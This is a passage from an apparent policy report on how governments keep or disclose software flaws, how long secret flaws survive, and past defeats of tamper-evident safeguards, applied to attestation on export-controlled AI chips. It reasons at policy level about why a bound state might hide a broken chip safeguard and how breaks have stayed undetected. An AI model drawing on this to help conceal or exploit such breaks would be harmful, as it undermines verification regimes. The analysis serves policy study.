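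After the NSA learned of the theft, it told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. Many organisations had still not installed the fix when the WannaCry attack began on 12 May. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted hospitals across England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

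The leak increased the pressure for openness. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as a response to experts' demands after the leak, and The Washington Times (2017) links it to the government's loss of control over its own hacking tools. But the charter's questions focus on whether someone else might find a flaw independently. Clary noted that theft is a separate danger, and it makes holding any stock of flaws riskier.

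Another government may have learned some of the methods without stealing any files. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it called Buckeye had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Others have linked Buckeye to Chinese intelligence. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools from traces of an attack, the danger Bao and colleagues modelled.

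For a bound state, a theft like this would be worse than an academic's discovery of the same flaw, because the stolen forging tools, manuals and lists of chips would show who had used the flaw. Even a wealthy and careful service can lose such material, as the NSA did. The NSA had kept its tools secret for years before then, and the public still doesn't know who the Shadow Brokers were.

### Britain and China

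Britain published its equities process, which it uses to decide whether to keep or disclose flaws, in November 2018. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs the process, and its default is to disclose. A panel of technical experts looks at each flaw first. If they don't agree to disclose it, the case goes to an Equity Board, which usually has a chair from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The centre's chief executive decides the hardest cases. GCHQ reviews each flaw it keeps at least once a year.

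In Britain the decision therefore stays mostly within the intelligence community, though its defensive side holds the senior positions. The American board, by contrast, includes departments that do little spying. Britain adds an outside check by having the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversee the process. GCHQ also exempts some flaws from its review, namely those an ally has already considered and shared, and those in products the maker no longer supports, since nobody would supply a fix for them.

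China has no published equities review, but since September 2021 it has required any company that makes or supplies a network product to report any flaw in that product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of the flaw. The same rules bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists unless the authorities agree, and from sharing an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

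A few months later an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that runs on servers all over the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

On paper, the rules serve defence, since the ministry needs to know about flaws to protect Chinese networks. But Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the reports from the ministry to an emergency response centre whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days, but it inferred this from timing, and Chinese intelligence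 has other sources of flaws. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, another Atlantic Council study, describes an outsourced system through which many firms pass flaws to the state, and calls China's domestic pipeline far larger than America's. Her interviewees came from the United States and its closest allies, and Uren (2025) particularly praised the American half of the comparison.

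These rules would limit who hears about a broken chip safeguard. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in NVIDIA's attestation can report it to NVIDIA, but not to BIS, CSET or a colleague at a foreign university, and she can't publish it until NVIDIA has a fix. If the flaw is in the circuits and can't be fixed, she may never be able to publish it legally. If the ministry learns of it from her or her employer, the intelligence service may learn of it too. NVIDIA would often still get her report, so the rules delay public discovery more than they prevent repair.

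### Flaws found by AI in 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws and coordinate their repair. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

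The order doesn't mention the VEP, so it leaves open what happens if the clearinghouse finds a flaw that the NSA would like to keep. The VEP charter should still apply, because it covers any new flaw of which the government "obtains knowledge". But it exempts flaws that researchers already intend to disclose quickly, which would cover most of what companies submit. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that the order requires no public disclosure and so lets the NSA and other agencies decide if and when a flaw gets fixed. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle does disclose flaws, through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. This eases the concern about secrecy for flaws that enter Gold Eagle, but not for those the NSA finds itself. Under the order, AI developers can also voluntarily give the government access to their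 most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

The number of flaws may be a bigger problem than the wording. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. A board that gives its agencies five days to comment on each flaw, and that disclosed 39 in a year, couldn't handle even a small fraction of that. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey of Columbia University and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the United States needs to change how it retains flaws because AI will discover so many. Companies are also making similar decisions. Guests on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power* discussed Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the government's equities process.

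Gazlay also said that most flaws "can be safely ignored", and urged agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This is sensible for hospitals and banks, but by these criteria a flaw that only lets someone fake a chip's location would rank near the bottom. The verifying state's clearinghouse could therefore receive a report of a chip break and not act on it.

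### Why a bound state has no reason to report

No government has published a review of a flaw in a chip safeguard, so what follows is inferred from the criteria above.

Suppose a government gains *u* a year from keeping a flaw secret. Let *r* be the chance that someone hostile holds the same flaw, and *h* the harm that party would do each year to the government's own people. A report to the maker ends both the gain and the harm, so the government should report if

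*r* · *h* > *u*

For a flaw in Windows, *h* is very large, because the government's own hospitals, banks and ministries run Windows. If *h* is 100 times *u*, the government should report the flaw when *r* is above 1 per cent. Clary's point also follows, because even an honest government keeps the flaw if *r* is small enough.

A safeguard that exists only to restrain the bound state protects none of that state's people. If a smuggling ring or a third country finds the same way to forge location reports, the bound state's banks and hospitals are no worse off, and its companies may even get more chips. So *h* is about zero, and the state should keep the flaw secret however likely others are to find it. An annual review wouldn't change this, because it would make the same comparison every year. If the bound state had a board like the American one, no member would have a reason to argue for repair.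 The commerce ministry would want the chips. If the foreign ministry feared a scandal, it could ask the intelligence service not to use the break, without anyone having to tell NVIDIA.

The published disclosure rates therefore don't apply to a bound state. The NSA's 91 per cent rate covered only flaws in products made or used in the United States, for which *h* is high. It would not have included a flaw in a radio that only a foreign army uses, and to the bound state a chip safeguard is much more like that radio than like Windows.

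A state may again have reason to report a flaw if it also weakens confidential computing, the technology behind NVIDIA's attestation. Chinese companies may rely on this technology when they rent GPUs in Malaysia and elsewhere. A firmware flaw that lets Beijing forge attestation reports might let another intelligence service read those companies' data. With a Windows flaw, a government could warn its own ministries and protect their machines in secret, but it can't do this so easily with a GPU, because the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The bound state would have to tell NVIDIA, or tell its companies to keep sensitive data off the rented chips. It would lose less by telling its companies, so I expect *h* to exceed *u* only where they depend heavily on confidential computing.

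A state also regains a reason to report a flaw if both sides rely on the same safeguard, as they might under a treaty. Then *h* is what the state loses if the other side uses the break against it. In the example of Carnegie and Carson's model, a state values another's compliance at 4 and gains 2 from its own violation. With those values, it should report the flaw if it thinks the other side has more than a one-half chance of also holding it. A state that gains as much from cheating as it loses from being cheated should never report, because *r* can't exceed 1. Moore and colleagues' game gave a similar result.

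AI tools that make flaws easier to find raise *r*. This strengthens the case for reporting under a treaty with a shared safeguard, but makes no difference under export controls, where *r* is multiplied by an *h* of about zero.

The two sides of a treaty might use different safeguards. The United States could run NVIDIA chips with NVIDIA's safeguard, and China could run Huawei chips with Huawei's. A Chinese service that found a flaw in the Huawei safeguard would then be in the same position as under export controls, since fixing it would help only the Americans. Negotiators who want each side to report flaws would do better with one design that both use, although each would worry that the other had built a flaw into it.

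The verifying state's own review could also leave a flaw in a safeguard unfixed. If the NSA found a flaw in NVIDIA's attestation, American companies' use of the chips would be a reason to disclose it, and the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the board and includes BIS, would argue for disclosure. But the same flaw might let the NSA read data on GPUs in foreign data centres. If the board kept the flaw secret for that reason, the bound state could find it independently, or steal it as the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue, and use it to forge attestation reports. BIS would then be relying on reports that another part of its own government knew could be false.

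## How long secret software flaws last

An equities board has to guess how likely someone else is to find the flaw it is reviewing, and a bound state has to guess how long its break will keep working. Evidence on both questions is thin because people who hold secret flaws don't publish lists of them. Most of it comes from three studies, whose estimates of how long a secret flaw lasts range from ten months to seven years. All three predate the AI systems that now search for flaws.

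### A private stock of 207 exploits

The longest estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is based on the records of a group that finds zero-days and writes exploits, the code that puts a flaw to use. The report gives the group the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is probably about as close to an intelligence service's as outsiders can get.

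The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. BUSBY held back another 20 to 30 as too sensitive. Three analysts dated the flaws from BUSBY's files and then searched the internet for signs that anyone else had found them, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. They counted a flaw as no longer secret once anyone had mentioned it publicly, even if that person thought it was an ordinary bug.

| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
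|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker supports | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintains | 13 |
| Outsiders found it and published it as a security flaw | 69 |
| Outsiders described it in public without seeing that it was a security flaw | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed it | 8 |
| A rewrite of the code happened to remove it | 21 |
| Unclear | 24 |

The discovery rate leaves out flaws that were closed quietly, such as the 21 ended by rewrites. Those 21 are about a fifth of the 96 flaws that either outsiders or a rewrite made useless.

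To estimate how long a flaw stays secret, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 flaws that had a known starting date and were either still secret in supported software or exposed by outsiders. About half were still secret, so nobody knew how long they would last, and averaging only the exposed flaws would give too low a figure. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a study, and they solve it by counting the time they watched each patient. In the model Ablon and Bogart chose, the average life of a flaw is the total time all the flaws were watched divided by the number exposed. If one flaw is exposed after two years and another is still secret after eight, the estimate is ten years, whereas counting only the exposed flaw would give two.

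The flaws stayed secret for an estimated 6.9 years on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter were public within about 1.5 years and half within about 5, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5. The 9.5-year figure is the least certain, because the analysts could follow only a few flaws for that long.

The model assumes that a secret flaw's risk of becoming public stays the same every year. With an average life of 6.9 years, that risk is about 13.5 per cent a year. Flaws that other people find tend to be found early. The model predicts that a quarter of all the flaws would become public within two years, but it took only a year and a half.

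#### Six per cent a year or fourteen

The report's best-known figure is 5.76 per cent, which is lower than 13.5 per cent. It is the median share of flaws that outsiders exposed within a one-year window, after Ablon and Bogart excluded those that had already died before the window began. The standard deviation was 6.79, so the share varied widely from year to year. The median was 0.87 per cent for 90-day windows, and the figure for a single 14-year window was 40 per cent.

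Four 90-day windows at the median of 0.87 per cent come to about 3.5 per cent a year, less than the one-year median of 5.76 per cent. This is because short windows often contain no deaths, which pulls their median towards zero. Ablon and Bogart warn that people can support almost any view of the risk by choosing the window.

The yearly figure is also lower because its stock of flaws included some that code rewrites had removed and some of uncertain status, all of which the survival estimate left out. The survival estimate is probably the better guide for a state that wants to know its average risk, because the yearly figure is a median and doesn't reflect how bad the worst years are. But the survival estimate comes from a selected sample, and a cautious reader would treat 6 and 14 per cent as the two ends of a range.

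#### What made no difference, and what might

Ablon and Bogart looked for features that predict a long life for a flaw and found none that were statistically significant. Flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, lasted 6.5 years on average, and flaws in closed-source programs lasted 6.9. Flaws in Linux lasted 8.6 years and flaws in Windows 6.4, but with so few deaths in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

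Bought flaws stayed secret for less time. BUSBY had acquired nine exploits from outside researchers, and seven of them became public after an average of 521 days. Seven cases are weak evidence, but a bound state that buys its break, as the FBI did to get into an iPhone, should probably expect to lose it sooner, since the seller may have other customers.

The flaw hunters whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that most of their exploits stopped working because of ordinary code changes, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. In BUSBY's own records, however, outsiders exposed 75 flaws and rewrites removed 21. None of the interviewees believed that a customer's use of an exploit had given it away, but they don't learn what customers do with the exploits. The study is therefore better evidence of how long exploits last than of how often their use is detected.

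It also gives no direct evidence of how often rival intelligence services hold the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws with those known to the public, using the public as a stand-in for a rival government, which they call a weak assumption. If Russia found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, they would still count that flaw as undiscovered.

### When two people report the same bug

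A second group of researchers used public records. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, took serious flaws that people had reported to software makers and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported. They published the first version in July 2017 and a corrected one in October, which replaced it. In July they had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug database for Chrome, Google's browser. Many of those labels came from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person who had reported the same thing twice. After they checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox both fell by about three percentage points. The October figures are:

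| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Earlier estimates of the share of flaws found again mostly ranged from under 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Herr and colleagues describe their own rates as yearly and dispute RAND's conclusion that fewer than 6 per cent of flaws are found again within a year. They particularly doubt its figure of under 1 per cent within 90 days. In their data, outsiders or the makers' own staff found 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws again within three months.

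The two studies measure different things. The Harvard study covers only the time between someone reporting a flaw to its maker and the flaw becoming public, because people don't report flaws that are already public. That may be a few weeks. More than 60 per cent of second finds come within a month of the first, so the pace slows after that. If Chrome's 10.8 per cent had accumulated over two months, the share of flaws found again within a year would therefore be lower than the roughly half that a constant pace would give.

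This bunching probably explains most of the disagreement with RAND. People who report bugs often examine the same new code with the same automatic tools and follow one another's work, so they find the same flaws at the same time. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws that would last. Ablon and Bogart mention groups that pride themselves on never using automatic tools, because reading code by hand leads them to different flaws. A service that planned to keep a chip break secret for years would choose its targets more as BUSBY did than as bounty hunters do.

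Neither study can be used to correct the other. RAND's sample is small, and outsiders can't check it. The Harvard sample is large and mostly public, but it covers only open-source code and mixes flaws that an intelligence service would want with many that it wouldn't. Its records are also uneven. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records.

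Herr and colleagues also looked at the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already found one and the software's maker had fixed it. That would be a rate of 20 per cent, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock of flaws those five were.

### Flaws that attackers were already using

The shortest estimate is for flaws in active use. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), of the security company Symantec, made it in *Before We Knew It* using the company's records of files downloaded on 11 million computers around the world. They started with flaws that were already public, used Symantec's virus descriptions to find malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download records for earlier appearances of those files. A file that appeared before its flaw became public had been part of a zero-day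 attack.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 paper, found 18 software flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had used before the flaws became public. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. Most hit only a few computers.

The gap between 312 days and RAND's 6.9 years doesn't show that using a flaw shortens its life about eightfold. Bilge and Dumitras counted only attacks on flaws that someone eventually disclosed, so their sample omits a flaw that attackers used for ten years without anyone noticing. Their records covered four years, so no longer attack could appear in them. They also measured from the first file on a Symantec customer's computer, not from the discovery of the flaw. The 312 days is therefore how long attacks ran in the cases where the flaw came to light, and the true average for used flaws must be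 longer.

Another of their results matters more for a chip safeguard. For 11 of the 18 flaws, nobody had realised that attackers used the flaw before disclosure, even after it became public and the software's maker knew about it. A search through old records revealed the earlier use, and a verifying state would need to make a similar search.

Disclosure also brought in new attackers. Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks using a flaw rose between twofold and 100,000-fold once it was public. The surge fades as users install the fix, but they could not install one for a flaw in a chip's circuits.

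### AI systems that find flaws

In all three studies, people searched for flaws with the help of fairly simple automatic tools. Since 2025, AI systems have done a growing share of the searching. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, as well as 18 real ones.

A month earlier, Google had described a case close to the one a bound state should worry about, in which it took both intelligence and AI to rediscover a flaw that attackers were keeping secret. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, but they couldn't tell what the flaw was. They gave the clues to Big Sleep, Google's flaw-finding AI, which found it, and SQLite's developers fixed it.

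The number of flaws found grew quickly in 2026. OpenSSL had 57 flaws in the Harvard sample over three years. In January it published 12 in a single release, all found by AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with AI. Some had been in the code for more than 25 years. In February Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In April it said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands more, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. More than 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed at that point.

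These are companies' claims about their own products, and the people who maintain the software have had mixed experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026 because so many were worthless text written by AI. But the quality of reports improved. In March Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that the number of reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct. He also said that every day the team saw different people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before.

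Tarreau's remark is the most direct sign that rediscovery has become more common, although he gave no rate. It also suggests that RAND's figures are now too low for any flaw these systems can find. No published study seems to have repeated RAND's analysis on a stock of flaws from this period.

AI also undermines the assumption that the risk of losing a flaw is constant. At a constant 13.5 per cent a year, a service with ten secret flaws loses one or two in a normal year. A new AI model can expose several at once, because it searches all the old code in a few weeks and finds every flaw of the kind it is good at. Holding many flaws therefore protects a service less against AI than against a few human researchers working at random. But the service can use the same models to look for replacements. Even before AI, BUSBY took a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

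### Will the flaws run out?

If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, the stock of secret flaws should shrink until few are left. Long before AI could test this, security experts disagreed about how common flaws are. Ablon and Bogart cite Dan Geer, who in 2014 thought flaws were so sparse that the American government could buy them all, and Bruce Schneier, later a co-author of the Harvard study, who thought they were plentiful.

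Frequent rediscovery of the same flaws would be a sign that the supply of undiscovered ones is running low. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and find 100 flaws each. If 50 are the same, the program probably contains about 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 in all, and the teams have already found three quarters of them. If only 5 are the same, it probably contains about 2,000, and they have found about a tenth.

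Mozilla is optimistic. In April 2026, after Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws in Firefox, Mozilla argued that a program has a finite number of flaws and that defenders could at last find them all. Defenders have the advantage that they can search code before releasing it, which leaves attackers with only the flaws that the defenders missed.

The main objection is that duplicates among people using the same tool show only that the tool has run out of flaws it can find. The calculation assumes that the two teams search independently, and two people using the same AI model do not. In a two-week search of Firefox that Mozilla and Anthropic reported in March, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws. A few weeks later Mythos Preview, a stronger model, found 12 times as many. The second search may also have been more thorough, so the better model may not explain the whole increase, but the first search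 was far from complete.

Programmers also keep adding code. Ablon and Bogart note that browser makers release new versions constantly and so introduce new bugs faster than the makers of slow-changing products such as routers. A small program that rarely changes is therefore more likely than Firefox to run out of undiscovered flaws. The firmware that handles attestation on a chip could be such a program if its maker kept it small and stopped adding features, but a new generation of chips every year or two makes that harder.

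### How far the figures apply to chips

None of the three studies sampled chip safeguards. RAND's data came mostly from commercial software, and Ablon and Bogart note that a single source may not represent hardware or firmware. Their figures could be too high or too low for chips, depending on the kind of flaw.

**Fewer people are looking.** Bugcrowd, a company that organises bug hunting, had more than 26,000 registered researchers when RAND did its study, although ten of them had earned 23 per cent of the money. Very few people study the security of data-centre GPUs. One card costs tens of thousands of dollars, and although anyone can rent one by the hour, renters can't open it or wire it to a laboratory instrument. The number of chips in use doesn't make up for this, because companies own them, not hobbyists. Chrome is a rough parallel. In 2009, soon after its release, no two people reported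 the same serious flaw in it, which Herr and colleagues think may reflect how few people were examining it.

This could change suddenly. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that once someone publishes a flaw, many others start examining the same code, and that a hint that a bug exists is enough for an expert to find it. The first good paper on forging a GPU's location would probably attract several more, and so would a law that makes the safeguard matter.

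RAND found that closed programs keep their flaws no longer than open ones, but this is only slightly reassuring for AI chips, whose closed designs are harder to inspect than closed software. Anyone can buy a copy of Windows and take the program apart. A chip's firmware is harder to get at if its maker encrypts it, and the circuits are visible only under a microscope, layer by layer. If an analyst can extract the firmware, current AI models can turn it back into readable code and search that for flaws. AI helps much less with circuits unless the user has the design files. NVIDIA has those files and a foreign intelligence service would have to steal them, so AI should help the chip's maker more than the intelligence service in finding circuit flaws.

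**Repair depends on where the flaw is.** A firmware flaw may well be shorter-lived than RAND's average, because attestation pushes owners to keep firmware current, whereas old versions of ordinary software stay in use, and exploitable, for years. A circuit flaw is more like the 13 exploits in abandoned software, which Ablon and Bogart call "immortal" and left out of their life expectancy estimate because nobody would ever fix the flaws.

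The closest case in the Harvard data is a 2015 flaw in the secure area of Qualcomm's phone chips, which is meant to protect secrets even if the rest of the phone is compromised. Gal Beniamini, an independent researcher, and Qualcomm's own staff both found it, but one case is not enough to estimate how often a chip company and an outsider find the same flaw in protected code.

**A public flaw may not look like a break.** Official descriptions can understate flaws. BUSBY had been using one flaw to gain higher privileges on a system, while the public entry described it as a way to crash the system. Someone could likewise report a GPU bug as a cause of crashes, and NVIDIA could fix it under that description, without anyone noticing that it also allowed forged attestation reports. Such a flaw would count as discovered in RAND's statistics, but the verifying state would still not know that its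 safeguard had failed.

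## Hardware safeguards known to have been defeated and how that came to light

A secret chip break resembles a government defeating a device that others rely on while still reporting that all is well. It is less like keeping a software flaw secret, because people who do that are seldom pretending to obey a rule. One well-documented case of a government secretly defeating such a device occurred at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. In Stuxnet and Operation Triangulation, states probably defeated safeguards that protected someone else. University teams have also broken the attestation of server processors, which NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on.

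### The Sochi sample bottles

Under World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) rules, an athlete pours a urine sample into two bottles, A and B, and seals them while an official watches. A laboratory tests the A bottle and keeps the B bottle sealed in case someone disputes the result. The Swiss company Berlinger made the bottles, and nobody was supposed to be able to remove the cap without breaking it. The sealed B bottle therefore let WADA check a laboratory it didn't trust, much as a signed report is meant to let a verifying state check a data centre.

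At first Russia could hide doping without opening the sample bottles. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, reported in *The Independent Person Report* (2016) that from 2011 the Moscow laboratory told the deputy sports minister about every positive result. The deputy minister replied "save" or "quarantine", and if the answer was "save", the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database. McLaren eventually found more than 500 of these false negatives. The equivalent for chips would be a state bound by an agreement running the server that checks its own chips.

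The method worked only while nobody else tested the samples. In September 2012 WADA unexpectedly asked Moscow to send both bottles of 67 samples to a laboratory in Lausanne. The Moscow staff replaced the urine in the A bottles of ten athletes they knew had doped, but they couldn't open the B bottles. McLaren concluded that this request helped set off the project to open them. Russia's security service, the FSB, first opened one in February 2013, about five months after the request.

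Foreign experts worked in the Sochi laboratory during the Games, so its staff couldn't simply falsify results. They passed Russian athletes' bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer, whose pass described him as a sewer engineer, took the B bottles away and brought them back open within two hours. The staff then poured in clean urine the same athletes had given months earlier, adding salt or water to match the density officials had recorded. No Russian tested positive at the Games. The FSB kept opening bottles until December 2014 and disbanded the team that opened them the following July.

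#### Suspicion and exposure

Many people suspected Russia of doping in these years, but their suspicions did not draw attention to the bottles. In July 2013 the *Daily Mail* quoted an unnamed Russian sports official predicting that there would be no Russian doping scandal at Sochi. That November WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation. Two months later it authorised the Sochi laboratory, which had the same director, according to a disciplinary commission of the International Olympic Committee (IOC 2017). In December 2014 a German television documentary accused Russian athletics of organised doping, relying on a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency and his wife, a runner.

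The documentary led to the exposure indirectly. WADA set up a commission to investigate its claims, and the commission's first report came out on 9 November 2015. Grigory Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory director who had run the swaps, left office the same day. According to *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov* (2017), he fled the country eight days later because of threats to his safety. In May 2016 he described the scheme to the *New York Times*. The bottle break had stayed secret for three years and three months. It might have stayed secret much longer if Rodchenkov had not lost his job because of an earlier whistleblower, who as far as anyone knows had never heard of the break.

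By then WADA's side had held the physical evidence, the Sochi bottles stored in Lausanne, for more than two years. Nobody examined them for tampering until Rodchenkov explained what to look for. Similarly, Symantec searched old download records and found attacks that nobody had noticed before the flaws became public.

#### What the bottles showed

McLaren's experts found scratches, visible only under a microscope, inside the cap of every suspect Sochi bottle they examined. Some samples contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can, and two from women's ice hockey players contained male DNA. DNA tests on samples from athletes on the state's protected list found nothing wrong, because the replacement urine was the athletes' own.

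The IOC wanted evidence that would stand up in court, so it asked forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne to develop a more careful test. They learned to tell tool marks from the marks of manufacture and ordinary use. In their judgment, multiple tool marks were more than 1,000 times as likely if someone had forced the bottle open. The absence of marks was more than 10 times as likely if nobody had, and isolated marks didn't favour either explanation. A hospital in Lausanne measured the salt separately. The results for the first 127 bottles were:

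| | Impossibly high salt | Normal salt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple tool marks | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Isolated tool marks | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| No tool marks | 1 | 83 | 84 |
| Total | 13 | 114 | 127 |

Nobody can add salt to a sealed bottle, so someone must have opened all 13 bottles that contained too much salt. Only ten had marks that clearly showed this, and one had no tool marks.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many opened bottles both tests missed, using the same calculation that estimates the undiscovered flaws in a program. If the tests were independent, about 25 × 13 / 10, or 32 to 33, bottles had been opened. Together the tests identified 28, so they probably missed four or five. The estimate is shaky because it depends on an overlap of only ten bottles.

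The positions of the marks also suggested that 15 of the 25 heavily marked bottles had not been fully closed initially. The IOC commission thought whoever closed them had left them loose on purpose. A company that wanted its GPUs to run forbidden work could similarly help an intelligence service by giving it access to the machines.

#### What Russia said

Russia admitted wrongdoing by individuals but denied that the state had organised it. In March 2017 President Putin said Russia had never had a state system for supporting doping, but accepted that its anti-doping system had failed. The Investigative Committee, which was pursuing a criminal case against Rodchenkov, said its experts denied that anyone could open the bottles without damaging them. Vitaly Mutko, the sports minister at the time of the Games, argued that Russia's anti-doping agency had caught more of its own athletes in 2014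 than any other national agency. A bound state could offer a similar defence by prosecuting a few small smugglers while its own programme continued.

The IOC commission confirmed that the cheating scheme existed but found no documentary evidence that the highest state authorities had known of it. Rodchenkov called it absurd to think he would have acted without orders. He said he had left the minister's name off his memoranda so that officials could later deny knowledge.

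The IOC banned individual athletes, and 39 of them appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) upheld 28 of the appeals in full and the other 11 in part, because the evidence was not equally strong against each athlete. Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) contrasts the bobsledder Alexander Zubkov, who had a sample with an impossible amount of salt and mostly lost his appeal, with the skier Alexander Legkov, who had no such sample and won. According to FasterSkier, the judges in Legkov's case also saw some merit in his complaint that the expert had used empty bottles to establish normal wear. They would not punish him merely because a scheme existed. A verifying state could likewise be certain that the bound state had forged location reports and still be unable to prove which ones.

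### Stuxnet

Operators at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant relied on a control panel to show how fast their centrifuges were spinning. The Stuxnet worm damaged some centrifuges by making them speed up in short bursts, and kept the panel from showing the change. Axelrod and Iliev report that the worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and escaped detection for 17 months. IAEA inspectors could see that fewer centrifuges were running, but centrifuges often break for ordinary reasons.

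The worm was discovered because it spread to computers outside the plant. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found it while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. About three years later, in 2013, Symantec identified an older version that had been in circulation since at least November 2007, so the 17 months probably understate the length of the whole operation.

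In 2012 the *New York Times* attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed Iran's programme by about six months, and suspect its planners gave too little weight to the possibility that the code would escape.

A forged location report doesn't copy itself from one computer to another, so breaks in chip safeguards mostly wouldn't be discovered that way. The nearest equivalent would be software for forging reports that a smuggler copies and sells on. Stuxnet is more relevant for how it deceived the plant's operators, who had no other readings to compare with those on the panel. A verifying state that sees only what the safeguard reports is in the same position.

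### Operation Triangulation

On 1 June 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, announced that someone had been taking over its employees' iPhones using messages that the owners never saw. It called the campaign Operation Triangulation and found traces going back to 2019. That December its researchers reported that the attackers had defeated a hardware protection in recent iPhones, which is supposed to protect the most sensitive areas of memory even if an attacker controls the core of the operating system. The attackers got past it through an undocumented feature of Apple's chips that the phone's own software did not use. The researchers suspected that engineers had used the feature for testing or left it in by mistake, but they couldn't explain how an outsider had learned of it.

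The campaign may therefore have stayed hidden for about four years, though the 2019 traces don't show that the attackers already had the hardware method then. The attackers said nothing publicly, unlike the FBI, which announced in 2016 that it had a way into an iPhone. They erased the messages and kept their spying software in the phones' working memory, which a restart clears. But Kaspersky noticed odd traffic on its own wireless network, whose records the attackers couldn't erase, and then examined backups of the phones.

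On the day of the announcement, the FSB accused the NSA of infecting several thousand phones in Russia, including diplomats' phones, with Apple's help. The FSB published no technical evidence. Apple denied ever building a backdoor for any government, the NSA declined to comment, and Kaspersky did not name a culprit.

AI chips probably also contain test features that their makers don't publicise, and a state could learn of one by theft or from an employee. But a break that relies on a chip's circuits is not always permanent. Apple blocked access to the feature in its chips with an ordinary software update in July 2023, and other makers can do the same if their software can block access to the part that the attacker uses.

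### Laboratory attacks on attestation

The cheapest known defeats come from universities. Processors from Intel and AMD can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, for a customer's program and data. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, this area is meant to keep both private and intact even when an attacker controls the rest of the system. The processor uses attestation to prove to the customer that the protection is on.

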